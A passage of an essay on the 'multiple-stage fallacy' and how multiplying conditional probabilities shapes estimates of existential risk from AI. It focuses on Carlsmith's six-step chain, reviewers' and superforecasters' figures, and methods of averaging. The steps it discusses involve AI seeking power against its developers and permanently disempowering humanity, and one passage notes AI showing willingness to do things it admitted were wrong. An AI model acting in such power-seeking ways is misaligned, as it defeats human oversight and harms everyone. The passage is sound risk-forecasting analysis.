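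In support, AronT looked at the probabilities that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to its stages. Of the 15 correlations between pairs of stages, 13 were positive, so reviewers who thought one stage likely tended to think the others likely too. AronT warns readers to put almost no trust in this result, partly because the 15 correlations are not independent. A correlation between reviewers also doesn't show that any one of them has conditioned too little, since a pessimist and an optimist could each have the right conditional probabilities given their own general views.

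AronT also gives a mathematical version, using a logical inductor, an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. If a simple process produces the statements ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on, all of them consistent with the reasoner's axioms, then:

Pₙ(ψₙ₊₁ given ψ₁ and ψ₂ and … and ψₙ) → 1 as n → ∞

In other words, a reasoner who assumes that a source has been right a great many times becomes nearly certain that its next statement is right too, however doubtful that statement looked by itself. The result supports the intuition behind the trading example, but it describes the limit, so it doesn't show how much a person should update after three stages or five.

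All of this assumes that success at one stage is a good sign for the next, which isn't always true. A politician who wins a primary by taking extreme positions may be less likely to win the general election. Ignoring such a link makes the answer too high.

Kaufman did try to condition each probability in his estimate on nothing earlier on the list having gone wrong. For example, he thought the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. One commenter thought that if the freezing and storage went well, nine of the ten remaining risks would be lower than Kaufman had estimated. Kaufman's figures gave the freezing and storage only about a 3% chance of going well, so the commenter reasoned that if they did, something surprising must have happened. Perhaps cryonics had become a large and successful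 industry, in which case somebody would also be more likely to develop a way to revive people.

Kaufman conceded that the difficulty of fully accounting for imagined surprises was "a real downside" and a reason to take such predictions less seriously, but he still thought his model was a reasonable way to approach the question.

### Are the answers too low on balance?

None of this shows that real chains usually give answers that are too low. AronT is 75% confident that they do, but admits to seeing no good evidence for it, only repeated claims. Yudkowsky's essay has two examples, and for one of them, cryonics, the correct answer is still unknown. The experiments don't settle the question either. Wright, Saunders and Ayton found multiplied forecasts no better calibrated than direct ones, and asking language models to decompose events left their average probability almost unchanged.

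In a discussion of Kaufman's reply, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's forecasting tournament team, recalled that the top forecasters used the method "all the time" and that nobody had considered it inaccurate. This is one person's memory, and top forecasters may be unusually good at estimating each stage given the earlier ones, or at noticing when the multiplied result looks wrong. Still, the account counts against Yudkowsky's advice to avoid the method altogether.

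Kaufman's own evidence comes from business. Companies often multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate. If 5% of visitors put something in the basket, 40% of those go to the checkout and 70% of those pay, then 1.4% of visitors buy. These chains avoid most of the problems that Yudkowsky describes, because the company can measure each rate among people who have completed the earlier steps, and there is usually only one way to pay. Forecasters of one-off events can't measure the rates this way, and the events they forecast can usually happen in more than one way.

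Direct estimates have their own bias, because people making them can overlook how much has to go right. Kaufman thinks that going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. Laboratory evidence that people overestimate conjunctions also suggests that direct estimates can be too high. So when a chain gives a lower answer than a direct estimate, the error may be in the direct estimate.

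The argument returned to LessWrong about ten years after Yudkowsky named the fallacy, in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about AI by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In a review of the book, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog had multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. Anticipating the charge, he wrote that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier stages and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

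*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but replies that people who think they are conditioning can still do it badly. It objects most to Bentham's Bulldog taking an "outside view" of each step, treating general uncertainty as a reason for doubt at every stage. That objection has some force, because general uncertainty about AI is largely the same at each stage, and someone who lowers all five probabilities because of it has counted it five times. But a chain of five stages doesn't have to give a low answer, since five probabilities of 90% multiply to 59%. To show that 2.6% is too low, a critic has to argue for higher probabilities at particular stages or name a route that the five stages omit.

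## What the record implies for chains of AI existential risk estimates

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known probability chain for AI risk. It sets out six premises that, if all true, would lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, which could happen without extinction.

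| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at powerful tasks such as research, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
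| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

Carlsmith had little confidence in the exact figure. Low and high guesses for the premises gave him results from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would also have added a percentage point or two for scenarios outside the premises, such as someone accidentally deploying a system that nobody would have chosen to deploy.

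In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises. Small increases would be enough to explain the change, since raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, doubles the product.

### Carlsmith's answer to the worry about counting stages

Carlsmith knew of the multiple-stage fallacy. He agreed that multiplying the probabilities of his premises leaves out other routes to catastrophe, and that poor conditioning and the number of premises could also bias the result. But he argued that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

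As a partial check, he added an appendix with only three premises. The first is unchanged, at 65%. The second is alignment difficulty without the assumption of strong incentives, at 35%. The third, at 20%, combines everything from deployment to catastrophe:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.046

If the number of premises had been pushing Carlsmith's answer down, the shorter chain should have given a higher one, but it gives a slightly lower one. The two answers are inconsistent, since any future that fulfils all six premises also fulfils these three, though the difference is small enough to be rounding. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much to remove bias, because he had tried to keep his figures consistent and had got used to thinking in six premises.

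The appendix also reverses the wording to ask how likely things are to go well. It gives a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such systems by 2070, a 20% chance that there won't be strong incentives if somebody can, and so on. These are the original probabilities subtracted from 100%, so the result had to be a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. To find out whether the wording matters, one would have to give each version to a different group of people.

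### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked others to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2021) collects twelve reviews, including two added in 2022 and 2023. The table leaves out an anonymous academic who skipped a step and whose overall estimate was below 0.001%. The last column is a new calculation that leaves out the first two steps.

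| Reviewer | Steps 1 to 6, in % | Overall estimate | Without steps 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85, then 95 and 95 for two combined steps | Over 77% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 77, 90, 75, 90, 95, 98 | 65% | 63% |
| Lifland | 65, 90, 75, 90, 80, 95 | 30% | 51% |
| Levinstein | 75, 65, 65, 80, 50, 90 | 12% | 23% |
| Nanda | 65, 50, 70, 63, 64, 98 | 9% | 28% |
| Carlsmith | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 5% | 10% |
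| Tarsney | 55, 80, 50, 40, 50, 80 | 3.5% | 8% |
| Wallace | 10, 80, 30, 95, 75, no answer | 2% | 21% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90, 50, 80, 10, 90, 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25, 80, 40, 65, 20, 50 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 30, 80, 15, 50, 30, 75 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Thorstad | 75, 20, 0.1, 30, 0.5, 98 | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

The highest and lowest estimates in the table differ by a factor of nearly four million. Most of that gap comes from David Thorstad, who gave two of the steps 0.1% and 0.5%, but even without his estimate the factor is about 190. At the high end, Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, called the report clear and well reasoned but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He objected that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires a list of things to go right. He also used only three steps, so we can't tell how much of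 his higher answer comes from the shorter chain and how much from greater pessimism.

Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters. In May 2023 their median answers for the six steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40% (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*). They thought the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three much less likely. Their median overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards theirs. He was unsure how much weight to give their numbers on questions so far in the future, and their written arguments had not changed his mind much.

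### Two of the steps have in effect happened

By late 2026, the first two steps are hardly uncertain. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, an essay from mid-2026 ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity), describes a large improvement in AI agents and revolutionary breakthroughs by AI in mathematics and computer science. Carlsmith lists scientific research as an example of a powerful task. It is harder to check whether these systems understand what gaining power would achieve, but Carlsmith's 65% for the first step is clearly out of date. The rapid spread of agents also leaves little doubt about the second step, the incentives.

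Treating both steps as certain raises Carlsmith's original estimate from 5% to 10%. The change is largest for people who expected powerful AI to take a long time. David Wallace gave the first step a probability of only 10%, so his estimate rises from 2% to 21%. Thorstad's estimate remains negligible because his doubts were about later steps.

This calculation leaves the later probabilities unchanged, which is only a stopgap. They were already conditional on the first two steps happening, but only by 2070. Because those steps happened by 2026, the remaining steps have more than 40 years in which to occur, and researchers had less time to work on alignment beforehand. Both are reasons to raise the later probabilities.

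On the other hand, the 2026 essay expresses more hope than before that humanity can identify and stop a misaligned system, citing AI incidents that had so far been serious enough to get a response from companies and governments without being catastrophic. Carlsmith gave a similar reason for putting the fourth step no higher than 65%. He expected warnings before any failure that cost $1 trillion.

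### Three more chains

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) got a much lower number, 0.4%, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* by multiplying the probabilities of ten conditional steps. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, not the chance of a catastrophe. The first three steps are suitable algorithms (60%), a way for AI to learn quickly enough (40%), and a low enough running cost (16%). The other seven therefore multiply to about 10%.

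The breakthroughs in mathematics don't fully settle even the first of these steps, which requires algorithms that can learn nearly any human task, including physical ones, but they do make 60% look low. Raising it to 100% would only increase the final estimate from 0.4% to 0.7%, so the argument depends mainly on the other nine steps. The estimate also depends heavily on the date. In later comments, Sanders gave their estimate for 2100 as 41% and guessed 3% for 2053 "without much thought".

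In a forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a critic complained that the paper required too many separate successes, when a big success in one area could make up for a shortfall in another. The critic compared this to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. If the quantities are symmetrical, the chance is one half. Requiring all five to be above average instead gives (½)⁵, or about 3%.

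One author replied that the paper did not treat the steps as independent, because each probability assumed that the earlier steps had happened. That addresses dependence but not the critic's main point. If much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, then cheap chips are not necessary, and multiplying even perfect conditional probabilities will give too low an estimate. The critic conceded that the paper's section on running costs allows for some of this.

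The shortest of these chains is the five-stage one by Bentham's Bulldog. His stages are ways for things to go well, and the alignment researcher Max Harms paraphrased them with his approval. As Harms reports, he gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds AI that could seize power, 70% that ordinary training makes such AI safe, 70% that other methods work if training doesn't, 60% that people notice the danger and shut the AI down if neither works, and 20% that it can't defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is:

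0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The first stage covers the whole of the distant future, so recent events have not strictly settled it. Even if they had, the answer would rise only to 2.9%. More depends on the second and third stages, which both concern the difficulty of alignment. Suppose there is a 25% chance that alignment is hard, in which case each approach fails 90% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is easy, in which case each fails 10% of the time. Each approach then has a 30% chance of failing:

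0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

But if the first approach fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that the second fails too is 70%. Using 70% instead of 30% for the third stage raises the final answer from 2.6% to 6%. Bentham's Bulldog says he did condition on the earlier failures, so his 30% may already be the right conditional figure for someone with his views. The example shows how much his final answer would change if it were not.

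Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, such as humans gradually giving up power to compete. Bentham's Bulldog gives an 8% chance to another, the deliberate misuse of AI. His 2.6% rightly leaves out misuse because it covers only misaligned AI, but anyone who reads it as the total risk from AI will underestimate that risk by a factor of about four.

The fourth chain is unusual because its author redid it a year later. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* takes eleven reasons why AI might not destroy humanity, listed by the podcaster Liron Shapira, and multiplies the chances that they fail. The product rose from 37.5% in 2025 to 42.2% in 2026, mostly because AI had progressed and shown more willingness to do things it admitted were wrong. The author's overall estimate rose much more, from 3.38% to 17.42%, because the earlier one had included several large reductions for outside considerations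 such as the views of experts. The same reductions would have turned 42.2% into about 4%, so nearly all of the rise in the overall estimate comes from a change in how the author adjusted the product.

### How the chains compare with the experiments

Error theory and the 1994 experiment suggest decomposing when the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. Some of Carlsmith's steps probably are easier. For example, he could base the first on other investigations of AI progress. But he found the third step hard to think about. The fifth depends on the struggle to correct misaligned systems, which he wrote is difficult to analyse in any detail. He also said that the premises were too imprecise for a real prediction market. This is a little like the question about postcards to a radio contest, where everything depended on one part that nobody could judge. The chain may still help locate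 that part, which would not be visible in a single number.

The errors in different steps are unlikely to be independent. Of AronT's 15 correlations between steps, 13 are positive, although one reviewer, Soares, had combined several steps, and AronT split his probabilities equally to fill the gaps. Leaving Soares out gives a better idea of the size of the effect. For the eight reviewers other than Thorstad who answered all six questions, the products have a typical spread (one standard deviation on a log scale) of a factor of 5.7, compared with about 3.4 if each person's answers to different steps had been unrelated.

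However, people's opinions can be correlated without their errors being correlated. If Kokotajlo is right about everything, his high answers to all six questions contain no error. Reviewers could also agree with one another because they share a mistake. The correlations show that people answer the steps from a general view of AI, so if that view is wrong, several of their answers will probably be wrong in the same direction.

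The finding about extreme values concerns very large numbers, so it doesn't apply to these chains. Nobody has tested whether multiplication helps people estimate very small probabilities like Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, and Carlsmith's 5% isn't especially small. The broader idea that decomposition is worth trying when direct guesses are very uncertain does apply, but it requires parts that are less uncertain than the whole.

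Replacing judgments with data should help in any chain, and events have now supplied the data for Carlsmith's first two steps. Research can inform some of the others. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links his premises to narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Experiments can test such claims, but they can't measure how often misaligned AI takes over the world. Data also can't settle the last step, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. The superforecasters gave it 40% and he gave it 95%. Using their figure in his chain lowers his estimate from 5.1% to 2.2% without changing any prediction about what AI will do.

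Compression of probabilities toward 50% matters little here. One way to undo a moderate amount of it is to multiply each probability's log odds by 4/3.

| Chain | Original steps | Corrected steps | Original product | Corrected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95 | 70, 86, 37, 70, 37, 98 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Carlsmith, steps 3 to 6 only | 40, 65, 40, 95 | 37, 70, 37, 98 | 9.9% | 9.2% |
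| Bentham's Bulldog | 90, 30, 30, 40, 80 | 95, 24, 24, 37, 86 | 2.6% | 1.8% |

Both chains have some steps above 50% and some below, so the corrections partly cancel. For Bentham's Bulldog, the net correction makes catastrophe less likely, while Yudkowsky's complaint about middling probabilities would suggest it should be more likely. Poor conditioning or omitted routes to catastrophe would be better grounds for arguing that these estimates are much too low.

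### Averaging across judges

When several people judge a chain, the result depends on whether one averages before or after multiplying. Suppose one judge gives both steps of a two-step chain 0.9 and another gives both 0.1:

Average first: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
Multiply first: (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41

The first method ignores the fact that the same judge is pessimistic about both steps. The answer is 0.41 if one judge is right and there is no way to know which, but 0.25 if both are making random errors about steps whose true probability is 0.5.

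This makes a big difference to the AI estimates. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave all six probabilities, and their answers support almost any headline between 1% and 11%:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's steps, then take the average | 11.2% |
| Take the median for each step, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Take the average for each step, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Multiply each person's steps, then take the median | 3.5% |
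| Multiply each person's steps, then take the geometric mean | 1.2% |

The geometric mean is so low because of Thorstad. Without him it is 4.7%, while the average of the products rises only to 12.6%.

The same problem affects the superforecasters' figures. Their medians for the six steps multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their overall estimates is 1%. The product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products, so this gap doesn't show that multiplying makes people's answers five times too low. For the nine reviewers, the product of the medians is nearly three times the median product, even though almost all of them multiplied their own numbers.

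The averaging method also matters when a chain is combined with somebody else's direct estimate. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* takes an ordinary weighted average, with 40% of the weight on its own chain's 42.2% and 60% on a superforecaster median of 0.88%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same weights would give about 5%. The author acknowledges that the weights are arbitrary and that a logarithmic average was an option. The superforecasters were also answering a different question, whether AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

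### Where the 1.6% estimate comes from

The choice of average also explains a surprising estimate in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Its author asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probabilities of steps similar to Carlsmith's, but assuming that somebody invents human-level AI. The averages for the six steps multiply to 18.7%, but the essay gives 1.6% as its best estimate of the risk.

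The method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans have not seen alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random, then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. The essay is right that low answers have more effect than high ones. If one step gets 10%, the product can't be higher than 10%, however likely the other steps are.

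But the 1.6% is the geometric mean of the products, and a geometric mean is the wrong average for this purpose. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%. The geometric mean of the two is 2%, yet the chance of a catastrophe is:

½ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.20

Someone who has to bet on the outcome should use 20%. Similarly, the ordinary average of the essay's 5,000 products should be close to the 18.7% the essay started with, and the essay gives that average as perhaps around 15%. Uncertainty about the steps has therefore not reduced the probability by a factor of ten.

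The author defends 1.6% by saying that averages mislead when most possible worlds have low risk and a few have very high risk. That is a good reason to find out which kind of world this is, but not to report the geometric mean as the probability of catastrophe. The author sensibly suggests studying the steps that best distinguish these worlds, especially whether humans could contain a misaligned AI.

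The essay also calls its method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. Mixing different people's answers produces many combinations that nobody believes, such as one person's certainty that alignment is hard with another's confidence that humans will easily cope. With the two judges above, mixing their answers reduces the average product from 0.41 to 0.25 but leaves the geometric mean at 0.09. Correlation is therefore an objection to the claim that about half of possible worlds have a risk below 3%. The objection to the 1.6% figure is that it uses the wrong average.

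### Direct and multiplied estimates from the same people

The survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is more useful for comparing the two methods, because the 42 people were also asked for a direct estimate of the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe.

| | Direct estimate | Multiplied estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts | 39.1% | 29.6% |

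The direct estimates are higher than the multiplied ones, by a factor of 1.2 for the whole group and 1.3 for the experts. This is consistent with multiplying lowering people's answers, but the difference is small and may result from averaging the group's answers for each step before multiplying. If people who gave one step a high probability tended to do so for the others, multiplying each person's answers before averaging would give a higher result. Among the nine reviewers, multiplying first doubled the answer. A much smaller increase could close or reverse the gap in the survey.

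The survey has other weaknesses. Respondents gave both kinds of estimate in one questionnaire, so their answers to the steps could have influenced their direct estimates. They also understood "aligned" in different ways. Most importantly, nobody knows the true probability, so even a clear difference between the two kinds of estimate would not show which method is more accurate.

The reviewers provide limited evidence because nearly all of their overall estimates equal the product of their step probabilities, apart from rounding, although they didn't have to. The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose six probabilities multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. He had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern and may have corrected for it.

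In its survey, Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their probabilities gave a significantly different answer from estimating the whole, and if so, in which direction. Their individual answers are better evidence than any comparison of group medians, although forecasters who have just multiplied six probabilities may let the result influence their estimate of the whole.

The same forecasters also estimated a much shorter chain. They gave a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, for a product of 2.4%. That is more than twice their overall estimate from the six-step survey and twelve times the product of their medians. But the shorter chain allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and the definitions of the AI systems differ. The forecasters had given an 80% chance that the systems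 in Carlsmith's first step would arrive by 2070.

### Using decomposition to find informative questions

Forecasters can also break up a question about AI risk without multiplying the parts into a single number. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in a 24-participant project on what it calls "conditional trees". In structured interviews, experts looked for earlier events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated the risk of extinction with and without each event.

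To use invented numbers, suppose someone puts the risk at 2% and is considering two events that each have a 20% chance of happening by 2030.

| | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | 6% | 1% | 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2% |
| Event B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.2 × 2.4% + 0.8 × 1.9% = 2% |

Both breakdowns give the same answer, as conditioned assessment must if the judgments are consistent. But Event A is worth watching because the estimate will change a lot whether or not it occurs, while Event B will change the estimate little. On average, the institute's questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = 0.025).

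With only eight forecasters, the factor of nine is not very reliable. It also measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they could be wrong about what an event would mean. Still, the method avoids several problems with probability chains. A long list of questions doesn't push the final estimate down, and forecasters don't have to assume that every route to catastrophe passes through the same steps. In a few years, they can also score their predictions of the earlier events, but they may never be able to score an estimate of extinction.

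Such questions can also show why people disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that the questions most informative to forecasters worried about AI were mostly about alignment, while those most informative to sceptics were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities, though often debated, did not matter much to either group. Settling a step that one side finds crucial may therefore do little to persuade the other.

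A related project tries to keep the numbers while allowing for more than one route to catastrophe. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a tree of AI threats that a team built at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme. Users enter their own probabilities for each pathway and can see how sensitive their total is to each assumption. Adding pathways to the tree can raise the total, much as adding steps to a chain can lower it, so someone who gives every branch a cautious 5% could end up with a high estimate.
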